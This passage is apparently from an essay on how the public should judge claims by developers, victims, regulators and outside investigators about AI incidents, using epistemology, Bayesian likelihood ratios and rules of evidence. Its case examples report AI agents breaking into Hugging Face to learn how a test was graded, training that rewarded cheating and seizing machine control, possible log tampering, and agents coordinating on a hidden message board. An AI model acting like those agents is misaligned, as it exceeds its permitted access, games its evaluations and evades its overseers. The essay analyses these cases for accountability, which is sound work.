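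Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Some claims about incidents can be checked in the same way. If a company says an agent took no patient records and the records later appear for sale, everybody will know the company was wrong. If they don't appear, the claim is still unconfirmed, because a thief may have kept them. Later events can therefore refute a denial of harm much more easily than confirm it.

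In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposed tests of competence, honesty and responsiveness to criticism, which she intended for anyone with a high school education and an internet connection.

She ranks competence on a ladder from laypersons, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the relevant field. This works well for climate science, her main example, but poorly for a single incident. A prize-winning computer scientist who has not seen the transcripts may know less about an attack than a junior engineer who has. Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses is more useful. Just as a juror can ask whether a witness was at the scene and had good eyesight, a reader can ask which records a body examined, who chose them, and whether it had the skill to interpret them.

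Under Anderson's test of honesty, an expert is less credible if they have conflicts of interest, have been dishonest before, select data misleadingly or misrepresent opponents. The test requires more than literal truth, so Anthropic's incomplete public statement about how much AI had sped up its research should count somewhat against similar statements from the company.

A reader can test responsiveness by checking whether experts answer the evidence against them. Anderson imagines somebody who denies evolution and claims that there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier hasn't answered the evidence. Microsoft failed a version of this test when it took months to correct its account of the stolen signing key. Anthropic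 did better when it retracted its claim about Claude's beliefs and published its evidence.

Anderson also distrusts people who take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts. Applying this rule strictly to incidents would penalise a developer for warning victims promptly. It makes more sense to apply it only to explanations, such as claims about what an agent believed.

The larger difficulty is Anderson's advice that laypersons suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. Schipani notes in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that most science relevant to policy has not reached a robust consensus. Consensus is even less likely for AI incidents, because an incident may get only one outside investigation, by three people, while thousands of scientists study the climate. A reader who waited for a consensus might wait forever, so it is more practical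 to believe the investigation's findings to a degree.

### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that when people recognise someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace their other reasons for or against believing the same thing. They still remember those reasons but stop weighing them. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, explains that people are justified in doing this when they carefully judge that following the authority is more likely to give them beliefs that survive their own reflection than working the matter out alone.

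An argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz supports Zagzebski. People who know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do, but who sometimes overrule it, will do worse than if they always followed it. Zagzebski illustrates this with an experiment in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one flashes the rest of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green only three-quarters of the time. If their choices are otherwise random, they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

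Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replied that people could match the rats' score without setting aside their own reasons, by treating the authority's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh the rest. They could do better by following the authority except when it is obviously wrong, but to notice an obvious mistake they need the reasons that Zagzebski wants them to stop weighing. Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous claim, such as a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, can show that someone is not an authority after all, but Lackey argues that reaching this conclusion is itself weighing evidence.

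Lackey therefore regards experts as advisers. Jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony with everything else they have heard. This view suits disputed incidents much better. OpenAI and METR can both claim authority on whether agents tampered with the logs, and they appear to disagree. If each one's word replaced all other reasons, readers would have no way to choose between them.

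Zagzebski's position is still useful as a warning, because a hunch that the agents must have been hiding something is a poor reason to reject the judgment of people who read their transcripts. An adviser's judgment can be so much more reliable than a reader's own impressions that weighing the two gives almost the same result as deferring completely to the adviser.

Advisers should also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, but she has not seen the test results and cannot explain them. The Super Intelligence Force put itself in the same position when it announced, citing Anthropic, that the misdirected visa applications had stopped. The announcement may well have been true, but it gave the public hardly any more reason to believe so than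 Anthropic's own word did.

### The likelihood ratio

To weigh a statement, a reader can ask how much likelier the body would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. This figure is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, uses it to update the odds that the reader gave the claim beforehand:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the statement if the claim is true / probability of the statement if the claim is false)

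A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the statement is no evidence either way.

In an invented example, an agent has broken into a health agency's server, and a reader thinks it 50 per cent likely that the agent took no patient data. The developer then says that it took none. Suppose that developers in this position would say so 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 50 per cent of the time if it were false. A false denial need not be a lie, since the developer may have incomplete logs or have searched the wrong transcripts. The denial is 1.9 times as likely if it is true as if it is false (0.95 / 0.5), so the reader's odds rise from even to 1.9 to 1, or about 66 per cent.

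Next, an outside investigator agrees that the agent took nothing. The table compares an investigator who used separate records, such as the agency's own server logs, with one who saw only what the developer selected.

| Statement | Probability if no data taken | Probability if data taken | Ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's denial | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Denial, then agreement from an investigator with separate records | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 94% |
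| Denial, then agreement from an investigator who saw only the developer's selection | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 71% |

In the last two rows, the probabilities and the ratio describe the investigator's agreement, given that the developer has denied the theft. The ratios differ so much because the investigators have different evidence, even if they are equally honest and skilled. When the developer is wrong, an investigator with the agency's logs would usually discover the theft and would wrongly agree only 10 per cent of the time. An investigator who relied on evidence selected by the developer would wrongly agree 70 per cent of the time, because that evidence would not include anything the developer missed or withheld.

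The ratio determines how far belief should move, but where it ends up also depends on where it started. A reader who first gave the claim a 20 per cent chance would move to 32 per cent after the denial, then to 81 per cent if the investigator has separate records or 38 per cent if not. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same report and disagree, though both should change their belief much more when the investigator has separate records.

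A developer can also make its denials more credible. If complete logs and penalties for false statements reduced the chance of a wrong denial from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the ratio would rise to 9.5, and a denial alone would raise the reader's confidence that it is true from 50 to about 90 per cent.

### Independence and the number of agreeing bodies

Goldman used the same kind of calculation to show why a novice should not simply count experts. If X and Y both assert a claim, the combined ratio is the product of two ratios:

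(probability that X asserts it if true / if false) × (probability that Y also asserts it, given that X has, if true / if false)

Suppose Y always agrees with X, whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 40 per cent of the time regardless of the truth, because the second ratio is then 0.4 / 0.4, which is also 1. Y's agreement is useful only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

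Complete independence is unnecessary. Goldman gives the example of an expert who hears a colleague's argument, looks for objections the colleague had not considered, and accepts the conclusion only after answering them. This expert's agreement counts for something because the expert might have caught a mistake.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who compared ten experts' records before choosing one to follow, since that choice is some evidence that the expert is reliable. The formula can accommodate this case, because such a follower is more likely to be agreeing with an expert who is right. Still, a reader should ask how one body came to rely on another before dismissing its agreement as repetition.

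In the health agency example, agreement from an investigator who saw only the developer's selection multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If each such agreement multiplied the odds by that much, it would take nine of these investigators to equal one with separate records. In practice nine would fall short, because they would all have seen the same selection, and whatever misled the first would probably mislead the others.

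The newspapers that repeated Anthropic's July explanation of its incidents added no evidence for it, since they all relied on the company's statement. Similarly, twelve analysis agents running on the same model in an investigation may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between one agent and one careful human reader.

Investigators can sometimes make themselves more independent, as the outside researchers at OpenAI did by tracing random messages from the agents' board. This check could reveal omissions whatever OpenAI intended, so their finding about how many agents used the board deserves much more weight than one based only on transcripts the company selected. But they got their copy of the board from OpenAI, so their records were not completely separate from the company's.

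### Admissions against interest

An admission by a company usually deserves more weight than a denial, because companies have good reasons to deny a real theft but very few to admit to one that did not happen. In the example, the developer denied the theft 95 per cent of the time if no data had been taken and 50 per cent of the time if data had been taken. If it must either deny or admit the theft, it would admit a real theft 50 per cent of the time and one that had not happened only 5 per cent of the time. An admission is therefore ten times as likely if the theft is real, and it raises the reader's belief in the theft from 50 to about 91 per cent. The denial raised belief that no data had been taken to only 66 per cent.

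American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Readers of a company's blog post cannot cross-examine the company either. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that even people who are "not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying, according to the text on FindLaw. People do sometimes confess to crimes they did not commit, so a legal commentary that New Jersey Courts quote is too strong in claiming that "no one" would knowingly make a harmful statement about themselves unless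 it were true. In criminal cases, the federal rule also requires corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate a statement is trustworthy if it exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

The *Williamson* case also shows how to read a document that mixes admissions with excuses. A man caught with cocaine in his car confessed but said the drugs belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, because a damaging truth can make a false statement next to it more persuasive.

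OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack includes an admission about rewards in training and a claim about improved monitoring. The admission deserves extra weight, but readers should treat the monitoring claim like any other favourable statement from a company, even if the rest of the report is candid.

Whether a statement is against a company's interest depends on what else the company could have said. Microsoft's unsupported explanation of how its key was stolen looked like an admission because it described several of the company's own mistakes. But saying that it did not know how it had lost the key would arguably have embarrassed Microsoft more.

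A company could also admit a small fault to keep people from looking for a larger one. So although an admission is good evidence that the fault it describes was real, it is poor evidence that there was no other. Anthropic's July admission of a configuration mistake was probably not such a tactic, since the company itself later published the worse finding about its model. But readers who took the admission as a complete explanation would have missed the problem with the model.

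### Short records and mixed motives

Track records are less useful for AI incidents than for eclipses because there are so few incidents. An investigator who got 63 per cent of findings wrong would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting three in a row right, so three findings that nobody has overturned are weak evidence of reliability. It would take about 30 correct findings in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 10 per cent. Both calculations assume that someone would have noticed any mistakes. No investigator of AI incidents has a long enough history for the public to judge it by its results, as they can with the National Transportation Safety Board.

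Interests can also push the same body in opposite directions, as Anthropic's espionage announcement showed. METR may be lenient because it wants future access, but it also depends on donors who worry about AI and may value alarming results. A reader should therefore ask which particular claim would benefit the body and whether it had the opportunity to bias that claim, since knowing that a conflict of interest exists is rarely enough.

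*Williamson*-style caution about motives has limits, and some philosophers doubt that novices can judge experts at all. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the people who testify will not reliably lead a novice from doubt to a better-justified judgment. The worry is reasonable when two professors with similar credentials and the same evidence disagree. Bodies that investigate incidents usually differ more visibly. For example, one may have had the server logs and another only a press release. A reader can often find this out without technical knowledge.

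### Standards for each kind of body

Five standards follow from these arguments:

1. Judge each claim separately. A body can be reliable about dates and unreliable about motives.
2. Ask whether the body would probably have discovered the truth if its claim were false, and whether it would then have said so.
3. Count separate sources of evidence, however many bodies have endorsed the claim.
4. Give extra weight to the damaging parts of a statement, but not to the favourable parts next to them.
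5. Require more confidence when a mistake would be costly.

The last standard can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose that failing to warn patients about a real theft would do 20 times as much harm as the expense and worry of a warning. The agency should then warn them unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that the agent took nothing. The investigator with separate records brought the reader only to 94 per cent, so the agency should still warn them. That would be more than enough for a historian who only wanted to describe the incident.

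**Developers.** Readers can usually accept a developer's word that its own system carried out an attack, and its account of the date and target, because the developer has the records and little reason to invent the event. They should be slower to accept that the attack did no harm, that the model meant well, or that new safeguards would have prevented it. In the Medicare case, readers can accept that OpenAI's agent broke in, but should suspend judgment on whether it reached personal information until somebody has checked the portal's logs. A developer deserves more trust if it publishes its search methods and corrects its mistakes without being asked.

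**Affected parties.** A victim is a good source on what an intruder did to its systems, especially if the victim found the evidence before speaking to the developer. A victim's failure to notice anything is much weaker evidence, since the organisations that did not detect Claude's intrusions might also have missed any damage. A victim may also overstate its losses if it is seeking compensation, and it may overstate how good its defences were.

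**Governments.** The public can place considerable weight on documents that an official body obtained for itself, as in the Australian inquiry, and on testimony from people who risk a penalty for lying. A company's assurance deserves no more weight when an official merely repeats it. A legal ruling settles only a legal question, so California's conclusion that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack was not evidence that the attack was minor. A government body that ran the test itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute did, is a strong source on what the agents did but a weak one on whether it should have given them internet access.

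**Independent researchers.** An outside investigator deserves the most trust on questions where it chose its own evidence, or at least tested whether the company's selection was complete, and published enough of its method for others to find mistakes. By this standard, readers should accept METR's finding that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board. They should be less confident in its account of the agents' motives, which depends partly on a model's interpretation. METR made no finding on what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, so its reputation gives readers no reason to believe or doubt the company on that question.

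## When each body is expert in only part of the question

A body can be the best source on one part of an incident and know little about the rest. Here is an invented sentence about the Hugging Face attack: "The agents broke in to learn how a test was graded, because training had rewarded cheating, and they did customers little harm and broke no law." To establish all of this, somebody would have to examine two companies' servers, interpret what the agents wrote, study how OpenAI trained them, work out what Hugging Face lost, and apply several statutes, and no single body has done all five.

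Partial expertise is competence in some, but not all, of the questions on which a finding depends. One danger is that a joint finding contains a part that none of the contributing bodies could judge. Another is that someone who understands one part raises a plausible but mistaken objection because they don't know enough about the rest. For example, METR reported that agents had put more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, a total that included entries METR had not classified. A careful reader who added up only the identified messages and files would get about 69,000, and might wrongly accuse METR of inflating its headline figure.

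### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gave the name "trespassers" to experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatment and did not find these benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

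In Ballantyne's account, experts need enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A "hybridized question" requires evidence or skills from more than one field. He gives the example of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Why agents attacked Hugging Face is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends on server logs, transcripts and training records, and few people can interpret all three.

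An investigator may lack the evidence, the skills or both. METR's researchers understood how developers train models, but OpenAI's terms excluded training from their investigation. A prosecutor who subpoenaed the training records would have the evidence but lack the skills to interpret it. An agreement or a court order can supply evidence fairly quickly, but skills take years to learn, so a body that lacks them usually has to hire someone who has them.

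Ballantyne advises people who discover that they are trespassing to learn the other field or to give confident answers only to narrower questions within their own. But a narrower question may be hybridized too, even one that seems to belong to Hugging Face alone, such as how much customer content the agents reached. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the cyber tests, according to the summary quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could see which datasets the agents had opened, but OpenAI was better placed to say whether the datasets were related to its tests. OpenAI reported that agents had downloaded two private files from CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym, and this supports Hugging Face's inference.

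Experts can also make conditional claims, which Ballantyne treats as staying within their field. METR did something similar when considering why agents had accepted assignments from each other. It reported a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, said this could explain the behaviour, and noted that it had not investigated the point.

Experts who trespass on another field often assume that their skills will carry over. Ballantyne cites a 1991 study in which historians and high school students interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still outperformed the students, so some of their skill transferred. Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. Researchers asked middle school students how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried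 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he "only had to add".

A security analyst could make a similar mistake with agents, because analysts learn to infer human intruders' motives from what they take. Many of the agents that copied material from cyber tests already had the correct flags, but an analyst who saw the copying would naturally conclude that they wanted the answers.

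Schneier himself crossed into another field when he asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, which he called "an experiment that escaped the lab". But Robert Morris deliberately released a program that would enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage. A criminal lawyer would have to judge whether OpenAI's intention to isolate its agents protects the company. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions outside their field, but not to their investigating questions there, and Schneier only asked a question.

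### Doing the work and discussing it

People can be useful in a field without being able to do its work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from what they later called interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently. Collins acquired interactional expertise from physicists searching for gravitational waves. According to an *American Scientist* review of the sociologists' later book, he could discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not run the experiments or do the mathematics.

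Reading a field's papers is usually not enough. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the sociologists' scheme, points out that people who learn from the literature may not know what matters to the field. A lawyer who has read every report on the Hugging Face attack may therefore give too much weight to a detail that specialists would ignore. One who has worked beside security teams for ten years probably would not, even though she could not trace an intruder herself.

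Interactional expertise is often enough to ask good questions and to notice when a specialist has avoided one, but certifying the specialist's finding requires someone who could repeat the work or find any mistake in it.

### Who can judge each part

The table divides the Hugging Face attack into five parts. It lists the bodies that have both the skills and the evidence to judge each part, and shows where outsiders depend on the developer.

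| Part of the finding | Competent bodies | What only the developer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Network forensics: where the agents went, and when | Hugging Face and its outside specialists for its own servers; OpenAI and CrowdStrike for OpenAI's; JFrog for flaws in Artifactory | Which agent sent a command, unless it shares the transcripts |
| Model reasoning: what the agents wrote about their aims | OpenAI; METR and Redwood for the transcripts they received | What agents wrote outside the agreed period |
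| Causes in training | OpenAI | Almost everything, because the outside investigators did not examine the training |
| Harm to the affected party | Hugging Face; its customers for the use they made of their own data | What happened to copies that reached OpenAI's systems |
| Legal classification | Courts; provisionally, regulators and prosecutors | Nothing about the law, but often the facts about what its staff knew |

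OpenAI wrote that it had worked with JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, to reproduce the flaws the agents exploited and to check the repairs. JFrog can therefore judge whether those flaws existed, which neither METR nor a court could easily do.

Outsiders depend on OpenAI most for information about the causes in training. The company reviewed millions of past runs and described two that had earned the model a reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In the other, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time.

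These examples make it plausible that training encouraged the attack, but they do not prove it. Something else could have caused the rise in probing that OpenAI found during training, and the probing might have appeared without those particular rewards. OpenAI believes, more tentatively, that agents' habit of leaving notes for each other grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. METR has people who could examine that explanation, but OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the main model.

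Hugging Face and OpenAI counted different kinds of harm. The five datasets Hugging Face counted were customer content. OpenAI listed Hugging Face's own losses, including private code repositories and credentials for its internal network and messaging platform. The two lists do not conflict, but a reader who took "five datasets" as the total would badly underestimate the break-in.

### The arithmetic of a joint finding

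Suppose that a finding depends on four judgements and that each is 90 per cent likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66 per cent. A fifth judgement of the same quality would reduce it to 59 per cent. Each specialist can honestly report high confidence while the finding as a whole has a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake.

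The errors may not be independent. Suppose each of the four judgements is wrong in ten out of 100 such findings. If all the errors fall on the same ten findings, the other 90 are entirely correct. If no two errors fall on the same finding, 40 findings contain an error and 60 are entirely correct. The chance that the whole finding is right is therefore between 60 and 90 per cent, however the errors are related.

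When each body judges a different claim and all of them have to be right, the overall finding is more likely to be right if their errors coincide. Independence helps when several bodies judge the same claim, because one can catch another's mistake. Here, a falsified transcript could mislead investigators about the timing, the motive and the identity of an agent all at once, but it would still spoil only one finding. Shared evidence is still a danger, because it may make each judgement less reliable than its author thinks. If the transcripts are bad, the four specialists may each be less than 90 per cent reliable.

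A finding is also no more likely to be right than its weakest part. If three parts are each 95 per cent likely to be right and the explanation of the training is only 50 per cent likely, the whole finding is at most 50 per cent likely to be right, or about 43 per cent if the errors are independent. Raising one of the strong parts to 99 per cent would increase that 43 per cent to only 45, while raising the training explanation to 70 per cent would increase it to 60. Investigators tend to do more of the work they are good at, so a security firm may keep refining the timeline when access to training records would help far more.

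Some decisions require answers to only part of the question. To decide whether to warn customers, Hugging Face needed to know where the intruder had gone and what it had read. It could judge both without knowing anything about OpenAI's training. If each judgement is 90 per cent likely to be right, the probability that both are right is between 80 and 90 per cent. Adding a theory of motive would only have made the combined statement less likely to be true.

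### How a reputation spreads

Readers do not always keep these parts separate. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly for one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly for others, such as intelligence. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Pauling's prizes similarly made people more inclined to believe his claims about vitamins, and companies that sold vitamin C helped pay for his campaign.

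METR wrote that confirming the claims in OpenAI's technical report was outside the scope of its investigation. But in the report's introduction, OpenAI mentions that CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings" and that METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. A hurried reader might conclude that outsiders had checked the whole report, including its explanation of the training.

A claim can also gain authority when a respected body repeats it. The agents had taken over a customer's test environment on Modal, a cloud computing service. METR stated in a footnote, without citing a source, that this had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. OpenAI attributed the same claim to Modal. METR had transcripts of the agents' actions but apparently no access to Modal's systems, so readers should treat the claim as mostly Modal's. It may well be true, but Modal had an obvious interest in making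 it.

Readers can often tell from a body's wording where its competence ends. METR writes "we found" about patterns in the transcripts but "OpenAI stated" about matters it could not check, such as why the company had chosen certain dates. A report that uses the same confident tone for server logs, motives and law deserves more suspicion, because readers can't tell which claims the body was competent to make.

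It also helps to compare a body's conclusions with the questions it set out to answer. METR remarked in a footnote that the safety filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it clearly labelled the question as out of scope. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that witnesses in court should not stray outside their expertise, even if they admit they are doing so. That rule seems too strict for a footnote by people who test models professionally, but the concern behind it is reasonable. OpenAI also claimed that its safeguards would have flagged the activity, and a reader who forgot METR's qualification might think an outside investigation had confirmed this.

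The same paper suggests that judges and jurors can often recognise trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. In an incident investigation, a body's track record has to be in the subject of the part of the finding it is being trusted on. METR's experience with agents' transcripts is a good reason to trust its reading of the agents' reasoning, but hardly any reason to trust its legal opinions.

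### Five ways to combine partial experts

Investigators can combine specialists in several ways, each with a different weakness.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel | Missing skills; members can question each other | Time; a joint signature hides who judged what |
| Signatures for each part | Borrowed reputation; parts that nobody checked | Nobody may take responsibility for how the parts fit together |
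| Translators between fields | Specialists who misunderstand each other | Few people can do it, and fluent talk can pass for deeper skill |
| Adversarial review | Mistakes that the whole team shares | A second team needs the same records, and specialists must answer weak objections |
| Published dissents | A false appearance of agreement | Readers may give an uninformed dissent as much weight as the finding |

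Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that "we should never trespass alone". If a colleague from the other field tests an answer and finds it sound, the trespasser has more reason to believe it. But he recognises that the trespasser may be unable to tell whether the colleague represents the field well. If a panel of security engineers invited one machine learning researcher, nobody else on the panel could tell whether her views were unusual. The panel would learn more from two researchers who disagreed than from one who sounded certain. The National Transportation Safety Board reduces the problem by including several interested parties in its technical groups.

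With separate signatures, Hugging Face might sign the account of its losses and METR the account of what the agents wrote. Only OpenAI would sign the account of causes in training, so readers would see that no outsider had checked it. Separate signatures would also expose bodies that could have judged a question but avoided it. *Some thoughts about epistemic hiding* (2022), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, asks whether experts have a responsibility to speak about questions within their field, as well as to keep quiet about others. If they do, an investigator who had the evidence on an awkward question but didn't sign that part of the report should have to explain why.

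Someone still has to certify how the specialists' findings connect. Suppose one specialist establishes that training rewarded cheating, and another establishes that the agents wanted to fool a grader. Neither has established that the rewards caused the desire. That is a further judgement, and it should be included in the calculation with the others.

When specialists appear to disagree, as OpenAI and METR did about tampering with the logs, it helps to have a translator who understands both fields. Someone who understood both monitoring software and model testing could have asked the two sides whether they meant the same record, and this would have required no new evidence. But a translator should not sign the answer unless they can also do the specialists' work.

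Adversarial review means paying capable people to argue that a finding is wrong. They are especially likely to find mistakes in how the parts of the finding fit together, because specialists tend to leave checking this to each other. The main obstacle is access, because a developer that reluctantly admitted one team may refuse a second. A more limited review would give the reviewers only the evidence for the weakest part.

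Dissents take little effort to include, but they are most useful when tied to a particular part of the question. Readers should take a lawyer's dissent seriously when it concerns whether an incident broke the law, but if the same lawyer disagrees about why a model cheated, readers need to know that the panel's machine learning specialists did not share the objection.

Separate signatures with an adversarial review of the weakest part would probably be the best use of resources for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A full mixed panel makes more sense for a permanent board, which can spread the cost of recruiting and training its specialists over many investigations.

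### Why strict boundaries would do harm

Strict boundaries between fields could also silence people who are right. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne does not conclusively show that trespassing is bad for society on balance. Famous failures like Pauling's do not show how often outsiders succeed. Ballantyne himself mentions the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who apologised in 1944 for writing a book about biology. The book later inspired several founders of molecular biology, including James Watson and Francis Crick.

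The objection is stronger in a new field. Nobody licenses people to interpret an agent's chain of thought, and the practice is only a few years old. If governments accepted findings only from certified experts, they would have almost nobody to ask except the developers' staff. Transluce found the agents' requests in a Portuguese web archive, without access to OpenAI's systems or the government websites. A rule that only insiders could report findings would have kept that discovery from the public.

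Formal credentials can also be a poor guide to who has the relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans re-examined how scientists treated sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster reached their hills. Government scientists expected the contamination of the sheep to fall within weeks, but their assumptions did not suit the local soil, and restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how the land varied, but the scientists largely ignored them. The farmers had no qualifications in radiation science and did not need any to contribute. Similarly, Hugging Face's engineers may know nothing about reinforcement learning, but they know what normal activity on their servers looks like.

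In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley take a middle position. They argue that people who judge matters outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But to be justified, these people must also know whom to defer to and how, which includes taking the existing debate very seriously. Someone who disputes METR's account of the agents' motives would at least need to read why METR thought the grader mattered more than the answers.

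A body with partial expertise is better placed to challenge a finding than to make one. If a finding depends on four judgements all being right, a critic competent in only one can refute it by showing that judgement to be wrong. For example, a network engineer could refute any finding that depends on the agents having entered a certain server by proving that they never did. But to establish what happened instead, the engineer would need the same mixture of specialists as the original finding required.

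## What a certified finding should say

Once specialists have judged their parts of an incident, a named body can certify the result. Certification makes that body accountable for a precisely worded claim at a stated standard of proof, but it adds no evidence for the claim. The body stands to lose credibility or a licence if the claim proves wrong.

The outside report on the Hugging Face attack was an investigation, not a certificate. METR called its replies to the seven agreed questions "preliminary answers". It mostly used phrases such as "unlikely" and "cannot rule out" to express its confidence, and readers may interpret these differently.

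A certifier has to answer for its claims, so it has to word them more carefully. METR found the message board's address in 1,196 transcripts and reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. A certifier would do better to state that at least 1,000 agents used it, which would still be true if some of the transcripts mentioned the address for another reason.

### Standards of proof

Civil courts usually decide disputes on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. This standard nearly always produces an answer, but the finding looks the same whether it is 51 or 99 per cent likely to be true.

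American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. The phrase has no official numerical threshold. In a 1978 case, *United States v. Fatico*, a federal judge in New York surveyed his colleagues, and those who gave a figure put it between 60 and 75 per cent.

As with the decision to warn patients about a possible theft, the right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If wrongly blaming a company does *k* times as much harm as wrongly clearing it, a certifier who wants to minimise the expected harm should blame the company only when the probability that it is responsible exceeds

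*k* / (*k* + 1).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent, the balance of probabilities. If wrongly blaming the company is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 per cent.

The National Transportation Safety Board gives a "probable cause" in its reports without attaching a number to it. The term is unrelated to the "probable cause" that American police need for an arrest. The format is useful because the board can name several causes and contributing factors. Australia's transport safety investigators go further and set a probability threshold of about two in three for calling something a contributing factor.

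US intelligence analysts use a scale that ties words to numbers. The need for one became clear in 1951, when an official estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they'd had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The current scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203:

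| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst may think an event is likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it comes from a single source. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

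Auditors classify their conclusions by how much work they did. For reasonable assurance, an auditor tests enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's controls worked as described. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often mainly asking questions and looking for anomalies, and reports only that nothing they saw suggested a problem. Reasonable assurance is high but not a guarantee, and neither level corresponds to a fixed probability.

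These standards suit different questions about an incident.

| Question | Suitable standard | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did it occur? | "Almost certain" | Logs can usually support it |
| Who ran the agent? | Clear and convincing, with a stated probability of at least 80% | Naming the wrong company does serious harm |
| What was the agent aiming at? | A probability, a separate level of confidence, and the main rival explanation | The evidence is indirect, and a yes-or-no verdict would hide this |
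| What caused it? | The accident board's list of causes and contributing factors, each with a probability | Most incidents have several causes |
| Did the company's controls work? | Reasonable assurance | An auditor can test controls repeatedly |
| Did anyone break the law? | Whatever standard the court applies | Only a court can settle it |

The evidence about who was behind the attempted attack on the US Department of Education's website is too weak to certify. A tag that anyone could have added and a set of public test questions might justify calling OpenAI the likely operator, but no more than that. Researchers should still publish such a lead so that officials know which company's logs to request.

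These thresholds are for certificates and not for warnings, which a developer should send long before it is 80 per cent sure.

### Who may certify AI companies

No American body has the specific job of certifying what happened in an AI incident. Several new schemes will produce auditors, but these auditors will mostly check how companies operate.

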